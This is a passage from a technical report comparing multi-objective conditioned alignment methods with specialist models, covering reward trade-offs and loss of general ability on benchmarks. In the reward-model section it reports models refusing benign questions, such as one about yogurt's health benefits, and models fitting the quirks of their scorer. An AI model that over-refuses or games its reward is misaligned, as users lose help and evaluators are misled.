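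Alignment seems to fit this pattern. In preliminary experiments, Zhong and colleagues found that rank-4 adapters performed about as well as full fine-tuning on a seven-billion-parameter model, and they took this as a sign that a few directions could encode several preferences. If adapters learn as much as full fine-tuning, learning less can't be the reason they forget less. They might still forget less for another reason, but the Thinking Machines comparisons measured learning, so we can't tell from them.

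Training only a small share of a model's parameters does not guarantee that it keeps its other abilities. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence*, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA often adds strong new directions to a weight matrix that are unlike any of its original ones, and they linked these directions to forgetting. Full fine-tuning did not tend to produce them. Yuan's experiment on company filings gives more direct evidence. He trained only 0.034% of a model's parameters, and accuracy on the routing task still fell by 30 points.

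The mathematics explains how this can happen. Suppose an adapter has rank 1, the lowest possible, so that it adds the matrix c·baᵀ. For an input x, the layer's output changes by

c · (a · x) · b

A rank-1 adapter can change the output only along a single direction, b, but the rank doesn't limit the size of the change, which grows with c and with how much of a is present in x. If the internal states for most prompts share a component, as they often do, the adapter can shift the output on nearly all of those prompts.

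If a model answers a two-option question correctly 60% of the time, a rank-1 change to its final layer that raises the wrong option's score by 1 reduces this to 36%, and one that raises it by 3 reduces it to 7%. A change to an earlier layer passes through many nonlinear layers, so its effect on the final output need not be low-rank. The size of the adapter's contribution, rather than its rank, limits how much the output changes. That size depends on the learning rate, the length of training, the scaling constant and the KL penalty. But it is an imperfect guide to forgetting, since in Shenfeld and colleagues' small image experiment the size of the parameter change predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

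The scaling may also explain why the Panacea model that Karouzos and Aletras trained gained so little reward. They started its shared strengths and its factor s at zero and trained for 500 updates with a learning rate of at most 0.000001. Their optimiser, AdamW, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update, so the strengths could hardly have exceeded 0.0005. LambdaMix's B matrices also start at zero, but they multiply much larger starting values in A, and the result is then multiplied by 16.

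All the forgetting results here come from ordinary fine-tuning. Experiments with conditioned models mostly measure how well the designs learn the rewards they were trained on. For example, Karouzos and Aletras evaluated LambdaMix on the same three tasks they had trained it on. The point about rank carries over to conditioned models because it is a fact about matrices. The finding that rank 1 is enough for reinforcement learning is less certain to carry over, since a conditioned model has to fit many weightings with the same adapters and may run out of capacity sooner. In that case I would expect it to earn less reward, and any ability it kept as a result would again be due to learning less.

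I think the better reason to freeze the base model is that it makes the reference model easy to recover. Protection from forgetting is a possible bonus, which developers could test by training the same conditioned model with a rank-1 adapter, a rank-8 adapter and full fine-tuning. If all three reached equal reward and the adapter versions kept more general ability, that would be evidence that small adapters protect it.

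## Whether covering many weightings costs performance on the trained rewards

Most published comparisons between conditioned models and specialists measure the rewards optimised in training. They show whether one model can earn as much reward at a given weighting as a model trained for that weighting alone. Specialists tend to earn more at the extreme weightings. Results at intermediate weightings are harder to interpret because few experiments include a well-matched specialist.

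### Specialists lead at the extremes

Wang and colleagues tested CLP on news summaries with three rewards: whether the summary follows from the article, how many words it shares with a human summary, and a learned quality score. They compared it at 13 weightings with a rewarded soup, which averages the parameters of three specialists. At the extreme weightings, where the soup is a single specialist, the specialists beat CLP. At the remaining weightings, the version of CLP that copies every parameter consistently beat the soup.

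CLP trained for 30,000 steps and each specialist for 10,000. CLP drew its weightings uniformly, so each reward had an average weight of one third and received the same total weight over the run as in a specialist's 10,000 steps. But only 1% of uniform draws over three rewards give a particular reward a weight of 0.9 or more. CLP therefore spent about 300 steps near each extreme, compared with a specialist's 10,000, so it is not surprising that the specialists did better.

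Lee and colleagues report a more favourable result for their method, MAESTRO, which writes the weighting in the prompt. They say it matches or exceeds eleven specialists on Llama-2-7B with less than a tenth of their training compute. Their evidence for this is plots of the reward trade-offs. Their tables of averages over five random seeds omit the eleven specialists but include rewarded soups, which again are specialists when all the weight is on one reward.

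The table below gives each method's worst and best weighted reward across the weightings on BeaverTails, a set of prompts that invite harmful answers. Lee and colleagues report the worst value and the gap between worst and best, and the last column is their sum.

| Rewards | Method | Worst weighting | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | Rewarded soup | 0.29 | 2.33 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.92 |
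| Humour, helpfulness | Rewarded soup | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| Humour, helpfulness | MAESTRO | 1.08 | 2.19 |

The soup probably scores best at an extreme weighting, where the rewards conflict less and the soup is just a single specialist. If so, that specialist beat MAESTRO there by at least 0.40 on the first pair of rewards and 0.16 on the second, because MAESTRO's score at that weighting can't exceed its best score overall. MAESTRO's large advantage at the worst weighting is over merged specialists, as in the CLP experiment.

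### What happens at equal weights

Karouzos and Aletras trained specialists for intermediate weightings as well as the extremes, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. To train their GDPO specialists, they standardised each reward separately before weighting it, as LambdaMix does.

On Qwen3.5-9B at the (0.5, 0.5) weighting, LambdaMix scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness, while the GDPO specialist scored 5.040 and 7.747. Both trained on 32,000 responses, but LambdaMix's schedule assigned only about a quarter of its responses to exactly (0.5, 0.5).

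An ablation in the same paper suggests that LambdaMix may do better than the specialist at a weighting, with a quarter of the training on it, because LambdaMix has two adapters and the specialist has one. Karouzos and Aletras also trained the two-adapter model with both the adapter mixture and the reward weights fixed at (0.5, 0.5), which makes it a specialist with LambdaMix's architecture. They report that its hypervolume was 0.8203 and that its scores across eleven mixtures varied by 0.117 for helpfulness and 0.169 for harmlessness.

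Those figures put a lower limit on its average score. Hypervolume here uses scores rescaled by (s + 9)/18, and it can't exceed the best helpfulness times the best harmlessness. The average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, so at every mixture

(helpfulness + harmlessness) / 2 ≥ 18√0.8203 − 9 − (0.117 + 0.169)/2 ≈ 7.16

| Model at (0.5, 0.5) | Adapters | Conditioned | Average of the two scores |
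|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO specialist | One | No | 6.39 |
| Weighting in the prompt | One | Yes | 6.77 |
| LambdaMix | Two | Yes | 7.04 |
| Two-adapter specialist | Two | No | At least 7.16 |

The two-adapter specialist beat LambdaMix by at least 0.12 and the ordinary specialist by at least 0.77. LambdaMix's lead over the ordinary specialist therefore seems to come from the second adapter or something else it shares with the two-adapter specialist. Conditioning itself lowered reward slightly, though the 0.12 gap could be noise, since Karouzos and Aletras report no repeated training runs.

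However, the conditioned model beat the specialist when each had one adapter. The conditioned model had another advantage in this comparison because its prompt ended with a sentence that named helpfulness and harmlessness as priorities. That sentence might improve an untrained model's scores too.

Across weightings, the pattern was similar on all three Qwen models but different on Olmo 3 7B. The next table gives the average weighted score after rescaling. (The specialists' averages cover five weightings and the others eleven.)

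| Model | GDPO specialists | Weighting in the prompt | LambdaMix | HoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.910 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.904 | 0.870 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.675 | 0.661 | 0.830 | 0.848 |

On Olmo, HoE also had a larger hypervolume than LambdaMix (0.7844 against 0.7625), though it used three times as many responses. The prompt-conditioned model fell slightly below the specialists, so which of the two does better depends on the base model.

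The Olmo specialists' helpfulness scores seem inconsistent. When Karouzos and Aletras merged the two extreme specialists in varying proportions, helpfulness rose steadily over a range of 2.95. The ends of that range should be the two specialists themselves, yet helpfulness varies by only 0.53 across all five specialists, including these two. Unless the merged models came from different runs, one of these figures must be wrong, and LambdaMix's very large lead over the Olmo specialists deserves some suspicion.

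### Which weightings the model trains on

A conditioned model can do badly at a weighting simply because training rarely included it, a problem a specialist avoids by training on only one weighting. Most methods draw the training weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters control whether the draws cluster near equal weights or near the extremes, where one reward gets almost all the weight. The shares below are for two rewards.

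| Dirichlet parameters | One weight is at least 0.9 | Both weights are between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 41% | 13% |
| (1, 1) | 20% | 20% |
| (5, 5) | 0.2% | 47% |

Lee and colleagues trained models with each of these distributions. For harmlessness and helpfulness, (5, 5) worked best of the three. For humour and helpfulness it worked worst, and the model gave nearly the same trade-off whatever weighting they requested. Sampling weightings near the extremes restored the range of trade-offs. A developer who copied the setting from one pair of rewards to the other could easily blame conditioning for a loss in performance caused by a bad sampling choice.

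The effect of the sampling distribution also depends on the architecture. Wang and colleagues found that CLP behaved much the same under different distributions, but that the choice affected a model that read its weighting from the prompt. In a larger test with three-billion-parameter models, sampling weightings nearer the extremes tended to make models respond more to the weighting but achieve somewhat worse trade-offs.

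An average over weightings can also favour a model that neglects some users. Suppose 10% of draws fall in a hard region. A change that raises the weighted reward by 1 everywhere else and lowers it by 1 in that region raises the average by 0.8, so training will favour it. In general, if the hard region has probability ε and the change has size Δ, the average rises by

(1 − 2ε)Δ

while the worst result falls by Δ. MAESTRO counters this by changing the distribution as training goes on. In each round it tries eight prompts with weightings from the current distribution, then updates every Dirichlet parameter aᵢ by

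aᵢ ← aᵢ · exp(−η gᵢ)

where gᵢ estimates how much a higher aᵢ would raise the average score, and η sets the size of the step. Parameters that lead to high scores shrink and the others grow, so the next 64 training prompts come with weightings that the model currently serves badly. For this step MAESTRO scores each response by roughly its rank in the batch, reward by reward, so that a reward with a wide scale doesn't dominate. The resulting models matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of rewards, though the gain was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness.

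MAESTRO targets weightings with low reward, which may not be the ones where it falls furthest short of a specialist. At (0.5, 0.5), two conflicting rewards keep the score down even for a perfect specialist. Lee and colleagues report that their sampler concentrated on such intermediate weightings because scores at the extremes were far higher. This may partly explain why MAESTRO trails specialists at the extremes.

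LambdaMix cycles through a fixed schedule of four weightings: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and a random one. Karouzos and Aletras start all four at equal weights, and by their formula the two extreme entries give one reward more than 90% of the weight after about 18 of the 500 updates. Nearly half the run therefore uses weightings close to the extremes.

None of these choices protects general ability at weightings that get little training. Every update changes the shared parameters, so a user who picks one of those weightings can get the side effects of training without much improvement in the trained rewards.

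### Conflicting gradients or too little capacity

If a conditioned model gets less reward than a well-matched specialist despite adequate sampling, the likely causes are conflicting gradients from the rewards and too little capacity to keep the behaviours separate.

The gradient for a reward raises the probability of responses that score above average on it and lowers the probability of the rest. Two rewards that rank responses in opposite orders therefore push the same probabilities in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues measured how often pairs of their reward models agreed on which of two responses was better, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On BeaverTails, the harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed 26% of the time, and the humour and helpfulness models agreed 36% of the time. Two models that scored different qualities of a summary agreed 44% of the time.

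The choice of sampling distribution mattered more for humour and helpfulness than for harmlessness and helpfulness, which should have been the hardest pair to train if conflict alone caused the difficulty. Disagreement between the reward models is therefore at best a rough guide to how hard a pair is to train. That disagreement was also measured from rankings, so testing the explanation directly would require comparing gradients at several weightings during training.

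A shortage of capacity should ease as the model grows, and Wang and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that it does. For one pair of rewards, a 60-million-parameter model with the weighting in its prompt produced the same trade-off at every weighting, while a 770-million-parameter model produced a much better spread of trade-offs. The pattern was less regular for other rewards. The final-layer version of CLP produced only a small range of trade-offs even with three billion parameters, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a bottleneck in what that layer can represent.

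A narrow range of trade-offs doesn't always mean that the model lacks capacity. When Lee and colleagues paired a different summary reward with faithfulness to the original post, MAESTRO collapsed to a single trade-off. But the separately trained specialists barely differed either, so there was little trade-off between the two rewards to learn. Without the specialists for comparison, the collapse would have looked like a failure of conditioning.

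Incomplete conditioning can also look like a capacity problem. Any part of the model's behaviour that ignores the weighting trains on the average weights, which are (0.5, 0.5) if the sampling is symmetric. A specialist at (1, 0) trains on a weight of 1. Halving a reward's weight limits its pull as much as doubling β would. For the part that ignores the weighting, Lee and colleagues therefore derive

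β_conditioned = β_specialist / M

where M is the number of rewards. With the smaller β, MAESTRO's reward trade-offs improved. They also multiplied the divergence that training aimed for by M, so they acknowledge that the looser limit may explain part of the gain. For general ability this is a mixed result, because a conditioned model that catches up with specialists by drifting further from the reference model may lose more of what it knew.

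### Scores from unfamiliar reward models

A higher score may also mean only that the model has learned the quirks of the reward model that scores it. Lee and colleagues re-scored existing responses with reward models not used in training. Rewards-in-Context's performance collapsed in this test, but MAESTRO stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF.

Rewards-in-Context learns by imitating responses labelled with their reward-model scores, so it reproduces whatever those models scored highly. MAESTRO optimises the same scores by reinforcement learning and could also have exploited them, so its good result under new scorers is evidence that it improved something beyond those scores.

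MAESTRO's transfer between reward pairs is a further sign of this. Lee and colleagues trained it on one pair of rewards and then changed only the prompt to ask for the other pair. Its responses spanned four to five times the range the model had covered before reinforcement learning. The two pairs share helpfulness, so the transfer is less impressive than it would be between unrelated rewards.

To evaluate CLP, Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general language model, to compare summaries of 2,000 articles for conciseness and quality. The full version of CLP had a 4.9% higher win rate than merged specialists, and the version that copies only attention parameters had a 9.5% higher win rate. Karouzos and Aletras did not run a similar check on PKU-SafeRLHF, so LambdaMix's advantage there could partly reflect a better fit to the scorer. A better fit is unlikely to explain all of its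 results, because LambdaMix also did well on mathematics with checkable answers.

The new scorers also exposed a fault in the HH-RLHF harmlessness reward. At weightings that favoured harmlessness, models refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, but the new scorer penalised them.

This fault affected every method that Lee and colleagues tested, including the specialists, so it is part of the alignment tax rather than the conditioning cost. It still affects how to read the comparisons, because a conditioned model that gets better at refusing yogurt questions improves relative to a specialist in the reward plots while becoming less useful for ordinary knowledge questions. A benchmark that makes the model write its answers might count the refusals as lost knowledge, while one that only compares the probabilities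 of four options might miss them.

### Why equal reward does not imply equal ability

A conditioned model that earns as much reward as the specialists may still have lost more general ability than they did. Inferring otherwise requires several assumptions, most of which are weak.

One is that the rewards are equal at the given weighting. The results above don't support this at the extremes. At intermediate weightings, CLP was compared with merged models, and the two-adapter specialist, which is the closest match for LambdaMix, did slightly better than LambdaMix.

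Another assumption is that better answers get higher rewards. MAESTRO's results under new scorers support this on BeaverTails, but the yogurt refusals show that a model can earn a high reward by withholding information it could have given.

Even a sound reward doesn't measure how much the model changed to earn it. In the three-answer example, the optimal model at (1, 0) with β = 0.25 earns a reward of 0.92 with a divergence of 0.45 nats. A model that gives the full answer 92% of the time and refuses otherwise earns the same reward with a divergence of 0.82 nats.

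Wang and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the scores they plot, so the scores reflect drift, but only weakly. At their setting of 0.01, ten extra nats of divergence lower a score by about 0.1, on a scale where most rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two models with equal scores could therefore have drifted by very different amounts.

A severe loss of general ability would lower the reward, since a model that could no longer write coherent sentences would score badly for helpfulness, but a smaller loss might not. Kim and colleagues' Llama model lost 8.6 points on GSM8K while improving on its training objective, and Shenfeld and colleagues found very different amounts of forgetting at similar accuracy on the new task. Models that do equally well in training can therefore lose different amounts of ability elsewhere, although neither experiment involved conditioned models.

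When a model runs short of capacity, its scores on the trained rewards are a particularly poor measure of the damage, because the training objective preserves performance only on those rewards. A conditioned model could therefore match the specialists on every trained reward by giving up more of its other abilities than they do.

A lower reward does not reliably indicate lower general ability either. A conditioned model that gets a lower reward than a specialist at the weighting (1, 0) may have moved less from the reference model, and it could answer more GSM8K problems correctly than the specialist.

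## What benchmark results for steerable models show

A direct test of whether conditioning reduces general ability would compare a conditioned model with a specialist for the same weighting, on benchmarks that neither had trained on. None of the five studies in the table below does exactly this. Karouzos and Aletras compare the two kinds of model on mathematics problems, but they also reward correct answers during training. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* covers four ordinary benchmarks, but its users adjust the strength of alignment rather than the balance between rewards. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) train models on four values at once and test them on GSM8K and GPQA, but they don't vary the balance.

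| Study | Models | Tests of general ability | Settings tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and Aletras | Four, with 4 to 27 billion parameters | None (GSM8K accuracy is a trained reward) | Eleven weightings | Reference model and specialists | Accuracy from 47.0% to 95.3% on the largest model, depending on the weighting |
| *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU, its Chinese counterpart CMMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA | Five alignment strengths | Reference model | At the highest strength, GSM8K down 16.7 points for Qwen and 2.3 for Llama |
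| Kim and Lee | Four, with 3 to 8 billion parameters | GSM8K, GPQA, IFEval | One prompt per method | Reference model and plain DPO | No large loss on GSM8K or GPQA |
| He and colleagues | Llama models | None in the main experiments | Eleven weightings | Reference model and five specialists | Trained rewards only |
| Guo and colleagues | Mistral-7B | None | One tag at a time | Supervised fine-tuning and other baselines | Trained objectives only |

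He et al. trained a conditioned model and five models with fixed weightings, all of which the conditioned model also covers. Running MMLU or GSM8K on all six models would have shown how much general ability is lost to conditioning at those five weightings. They measured rewards instead, and the additional experiments they list cover other models, datasets, reward models and numbers of objectives.

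Their training objective would also make a low benchmark score hard to interpret. It includes the penalty

max( 0, MSE( E[r], w ) − φ )

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the model's average rewards and the weighting itself, and φ is a tolerance. Outside that tolerance, a helpfulness reward of 0.6 at a helpfulness weight of 0.2 increases the penalty, so training can push the model to be less helpful than it could be. A poor GSM8K score at that weighting might then be behaviour that the user asked for. Testing the same model at a high helpfulness weight would help to tell this from lost ability.

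### Mathematics when correctness is a reward

Karouzos and Aletras attached two constraints to each GSM8K problem, drawn from a list of seven. The seven are writing the whole response as valid JSON, writing it as exactly three bullet points, using no commas, including the word "therefore", and limiting the response to 40 words, 60 words or three sentences. Accuracy is the share of 300 test problems with the correct number inside answer tags, so a missing answer block counts as a wrong answer. Compliance is the share of constraints that the responses satisfy.

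If the constraints are drawn evenly, 71% of problems have at least one limit on length. A model that obeys the limit has less room to write out its working, so it naturally loses some accuracy.

On Qwen3.6-27B, LambdaMix's accuracy rises from 47.0% to 95.3% as the weight on correctness goes from 0 to 1, while compliance falls from 97.8% to 74.5%. Both scores move in the requested direction at every step between the eleven weightings. These ranges show how much control the user has, but determining whether the model lost ability requires comparing its accuracy with that of the untrained model and the specialists.

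For those models, Karouzos and Aletras report hypervolumes and ranges of scores rather than accuracy at each weighting, but these figures still put limits on accuracy. A single model's hypervolume is its accuracy times its compliance. The untrained model's hypervolume is 0.4788 and its compliance can't exceed 1, so its accuracy is at least 47.88%.

The specialists' accuracies can be inferred in a similar way. Accuracy rose steadily by 75 points as the merge of the two extreme GDPO specialists shifted from the compliance specialist to the correctness specialist, so the compliance specialist scored at most 25%. The GDPO specialists' hypervolume is 0.8299, so the best of them scored at least 83% and the compliance specialist at least 8%.

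| Qwen3.6-27B | Accuracy with all weight on compliance | Accuracy with all weight on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | At least 48% | At least 48% |
| LambdaMix | 47.0% | 95.3% |
| Weighting in the prompt | At least 50% | At least 50% |
| GDPO specialist | 8% to 25% | 83% to 100% |
| GRPO specialist | 43% to 61% | 82% to 100% |

With all the weight on compliance, LambdaMix was at least 22 points more accurate than the GDPO specialist. Correctness earns no reward at that weighting, so the specialist isn't trained for it, much as it wouldn't be trained for MMLU. Training on many weightings therefore left the model with more of this untrained ability than training on one did. This fits the first section's argument that training at other weightings can restrain a conditioned model at extreme weightings.

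The GRPO specialist's score makes this result much less certain. GRPO combines the weighted rewards before standardising them, while GDPO standardises them first, so the two methods should train almost the same model when only one reward is active. Yet the GRPO specialist scored at least 18 points more than the GDPO specialist, and its accuracy could be above or below LambdaMix's. Two similar training runs therefore differed by nearly as much as the smallest possible gap between LambdaMix and the GDPO specialist. On the other three base models, the limits are too wide to show whether LambdaMix or the GDPO specialist was more accurate with all the weight on compliance.

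The scoring rule, which accepts only tagged answers, could also explain the GDPO specialist's low accuracy. A model rewarded only for compliance gets no reward for writing the answer tags, and it may well drop them when a prompt sets a 40-word limit or requests JSON. LambdaMix was rewarded for correctly tagged answers at other weightings, which could have kept it writing the tags. Rescoring the same responses to accept any clearly stated final number would show how much of the low accuracy is due to missing tags rather than weaker mathematics.

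Even if the protection is real, it may not extend to abilities that were not rewarded. LambdaMix trained on correctness at most weightings, and that training could directly help its accuracy when all the weight is on compliance. Chemistry and coding were not rewarded at any weighting, so they would not get this direct benefit.

### Losses that grow with alignment strength

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* first trains the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to hold conversations. It then adds one layer and trains only that layer, using DPO on UltraFeedback. The new layer starts as a copy of the network's first layer, with some weights set to zero so that it initially passes its input through unchanged.

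For each token, the model runs one path with the added layer and one without it, then blends the two predictions, as decoding-time realignment does with two separate models. A setting of 0 gives the model from before DPO, and 1 gives the DPO-trained model. A setting of 2, which is beyond any seen in training, gives roughly what DPO would have produced with half the KL penalty.

The next table shows what users gain and lose at each setting. Arena-Hard measures how often a model's responses to difficult open-ended requests beat those of a fixed opponent, as judged by another language model.

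| Setting | Qwen MMLU | Qwen GSM8K | Qwen Arena-Hard | Llama MMLU | Llama GSM8K | Llama Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.39 | 82.22 | 8.3 | 59.78 | 57.01 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 70.80 | 77.75 | 30.5 | 59.80 | 60.05 | 14.0 |
| 1.0 | 70.37 | 72.71 | 45.1 | 59.91 | 60.65 | 24.4 |
| 1.5 | 70.03 | 68.99 | 50.8 | 60.04 | 57.92 | 29.8 |
| 2.0 | 69.31 | 65.50 | 50.3 | 60.01 | 54.74 | 34.3 |

Qwen had lost 9.5 points on GSM8K by setting 1, more than half of its eventual loss. The first half-step was a fairly good trade, as Qwen gained 22 points on Arena-Hard and lost 4.5 on GSM8K. In the last half-step, it lost 3.5 points on GSM8K and gained nothing. Llama scored higher on GSM8K at setting 1 than before DPO, and fell below its starting score only at setting 2. The researchers describe the overall decline in reasoning as slight, which fits the MMLU results but hardly fits Qwen's GSM8K score.

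None of this loss comes from training for many reward weightings, because the added layer was trained toward one objective at one strength. At setting 1, the model uses only the path through that layer, so Qwen's 9.5-point loss is an ordinary alignment tax. The further loss at higher settings comes from extrapolation. The researchers also trained all of Qwen's parameters with DPO and reached a similar Arena-Hard score of 45.5, but they report no GSM8K score for that model, so the results don't show whether training one layer reduces general ability more or less than training the whole network.

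The experiment still helps interpret models with adjustable reward weightings, because changing the weighting can also change how far the model moves from its reference, as in the three-answer example. If a conditioned model's GSM8K score fell as the weighting approached one extreme, the cause could be greater drift rather than anything specific to the reward the user chose.

A clearer request removes some of what the researchers call an alignment tax. On the second turn of MT-Bench conversations, Qwen's score fell from 7.01 at setting 0 to 5.58 at setting 2. In one example, the model solved a puzzle about five coloured cars parked in a row. When then asked for the car colours from last to first, it listed fashionable colours through history. Adding "according to the above passage" to the request produced the right order.

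UltraFeedback contains only single-turn conversations, so training on it probably taught the model to treat each message separately. Keeping the setting at 2 for the first turn and changing it to 0.3 for the second raised the second-turn score to 7.71. It is unclear whether different prompts would recover the lost GSM8K points as easily.

The same mechanism can control the length of a model's reasoning. The researchers trained the added layer on short solutions to mathematics problems and attached it to a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A setting of 0 keeps the original slow reasoning, and 1 gives fast answers.

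| Setting | MATH-500 accuracy | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.83 | 3,667 |
| 0.5 | 86.40 | 2,291 |
| 0.75 | 70.85 | 480 |
| 1.0 | 70.40 | 440 |

Accuracy barely changed until the responses became very short. A reward for conciseness could also shorten a conditioned model's responses enough to lower its accuracy, so anyone comparing benchmark scores across weightings should also compare response lengths. A specialist trained for conciseness might answer just as briefly and lose just as much accuracy.

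### Four values with no large loss

Kim and Lee used UltraFeedback pairs in which each response is scored for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They assigned each pair to the value with the largest score gap between the preferred and rejected responses, then trained a separate adapter for each value with a weighted form of DPO. They merged the four adapters into one, giving each more influence on the parameters where its change agreed with the direction that improves its value. A final epoch of training on all four values repaired the merged model.

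The finished model takes a target score from 1 to 5 for each value in its prompt, rather than a reward weighting, so a user can ask for a 5 on all four values. These scores are closer to Guo and colleagues' tags than to weights that must sum to 1. Kim and Lee acknowledge that these prompts don't guarantee fine control over the trade-offs, and they test each method with its own standard prompt rather than across a range of requests. Their results therefore don't show whether some requests reduce general ability more than others.

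Kim and Lee found no large loss on GSM8K or GPQA. The MAPES versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored above their reference models. The two three-billion-parameter models stayed within about a point of theirs on GSM8K, and the average for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 40.29 to 39.99. They warn that "two tests cannot establish preserved reasoning in general".

Better formatting may also have hidden some loss of ability. Qwen2.5-7B improved unusually much on GSM8K, and Kim and Lee attribute this partly to the model putting its answers in the expected format more often. If the reference model had lost many points to formatting, a trained model could get worse at mathematics and still score higher. On GPQA, they compared the probabilities of the answer options, so the model didn't have to write out any reasoning.

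Plain DPO and the other baselines also scored about as well as the reference models on the two tests, or slightly better. In *MaPPO* and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, by contrast, DPO on UltraFeedback prompts lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score by about 10 points. Those experiments used other training settings, and *Flexible Realignment* also began from the base version of the model. Training caused so little loss of general ability in Kim and Lee's setup that their result doesn't show how a multi-value model would perform under training that causes substantial forgetting.

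TruthfulQA scores also need caution because models may have seen the test questions in training. Kim and Lee found 747 of the 817 multiple-choice questions among the prompts of the standard UltraFeedback pairs, and 576 in their own filtered data. *Flexible Realignment* reports that Qwen2.5-7B's TruthfulQA score rose from 56.37 to 61.05 after training that also used UltraFeedback. The overlap may not matter much, because the MAPES version of Qwen2.5-7B did about as well on the 241 questions absent from its training data as on the full test.

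### Conditioned and plain DPO on the same data

Two of Kim and Lee's baselines, CDPO and RA-DPO, come closer than MAPES to isolating the effect of conditioning. CDPO is the DPO stage of Guo and colleagues' method, and puts the requested scores in the prompt. RA-DPO adds reward scores to the preference data. Both were trained on the same 21,828 pairs as plain DPO, for about the same number of updates. The table gives IFEval scores, averaged over three training seeds. The soup is an equal average of the four value adapters, without the final repair.

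| Model | Before | Plain DPO | CDPO | RA-DPO | Soup | MAPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.92 | 35.30 | 35.92 | 35.43 | 34.57 | 35.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.74 | 39.25 | 38.32 | 39.50 | 34.94 | 39.93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.60 | 36.04 | 35.31 | 36.41 | 33.27 | 34.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.53 | 33.64 | 33.33 | 34.20 | 35.67 | 37.03 |

With plain DPO as a stand-in for the specialist, CDPO scores 0.3 points lower on IFEval on average, and RA-DPO scores 0.3 points higher. Learning rates differ between methods on most of the models, but all three methods used the same rate on Llama-3.1-8B, where CDPO scores 0.3 points lower than plain DPO and RA-DPO scores 0.6 points higher. At this scale, putting scores in the prompt made very little difference to IFEval results.

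Plain DPO is an imperfect specialist because it trains on overall preferences rather than the particular scores in the test prompt. Instruction-following is one of the four trained values, so IFEval measures something close to a trained reward. A comparison on GSM8K and GPQA would be more informative, but the baselines scored near or slightly above the reference models there, so any loss from conditioning was probably also small on those benchmarks.

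Kim and Lee's IFEval scores are also strangely low. They report 39.74 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 28.53 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lan and colleagues measured 73.5 for the same Qwen model before training, and Kim and colleagues, in their study of preference data, measured 80.55 for the same Llama model. Kim and Lee count a response only if it satisfies every instruction in the prompt, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. If something in the test setup lowers the scores, a gain could mean that the model adapted to the setup, and real differences between methods could be harder to see.

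Merging hurt benchmark results more than conditioning on scores in the prompt did. The soup scored below plain DPO on three of the four models, by as much as 4.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B, although it had a quarter fewer training updates. Kim and Lee's own merging method initially did much worse, cutting Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 39.74 to 19.96. Another epoch of DPO raised it to 34.01, and adding a term that kept the model close to the four separate adapters raised it to 39.93.

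That repair is possible because MAPES merges only once. A rewarded soup creates a new merged model for each weighting that a user requests, so a developer can't retrain them all. The equal average shows that soups don't always fail this badly, but a good benchmark score at one mixture doesn't guarantee good scores at the others.

Kim and Lee also tested whether keeping the values in separate adapters during training helps. When they replaced the four adapters with one trained on the same data, Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score fell from 39.93 to 36.41. This is some evidence that learning several values in the same parameters can reduce instruction-following. They don't call it proof of conflicting gradients, and their measurements support that caution. The gradients for the four values had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, so they pointed in broadly similar directions. At least one of the four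 differed in sign from the others on 71% of the parameters measured, compared with the 87.5% expected for four unrelated gradients.

Judging by how often Lee and colleagues' reward models disagreed, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict far more than the objectives used to compare CDPO, RA-DPO and plain DPO. The small differences between those methods therefore come from a fairly easy case, and a model that has to be both helpful and harmless could lose more general ability.

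## Testing a conditioned model for lost ability

To find out whether training for many weightings reduces general ability, a developer has to train specialists, each for a single weighting, alongside the conditioned model and test them all on the same benchmark questions. A gap of two or three points can still come from chance or from a change in how the model writes its answers, so the developer has to rule out both before attributing the gap to conditioning.

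### Choosing the models, weightings and benchmarks

For two rewards, a reasonable minimum test compares the reference model, specialists trained at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and a conditioned model tested at the same three weightings. Using three random seeds for each trained model requires nine specialist runs and three conditioned runs. The training would take roughly 110 GPU hours if each run took about nine, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model. The specialists should match the conditioned model in algorithm, training length and adapter size, and the developer should record reward and KL divergence at every weighting.

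The conditioned model also needs a test without a weighting, because some requests will not include one, and a model that reads the weighting from its prompt was never trained on such requests. If the weighting instead controls adapters on a frozen base, switching the adapters off should reproduce the reference model's scores, and a mismatch would suggest a fault in the test software.

Someone choosing between two finished models needs to test only those two, but finding out whether conditioning reduces ability in general requires several runs of each kind of model with different training seeds. Changing only the seed moved Yuan's routing accuracy by as much as 28 points. Kim and Lee trained with three seeds, and their IFEval scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.1 points. Much of that spread probably comes from randomness in how a model writes its answers, because the untrained models'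 scores also varied by 0.5 to 0.7 points on IFEval but did not vary at all on tests that compare the probabilities of fixed answers.

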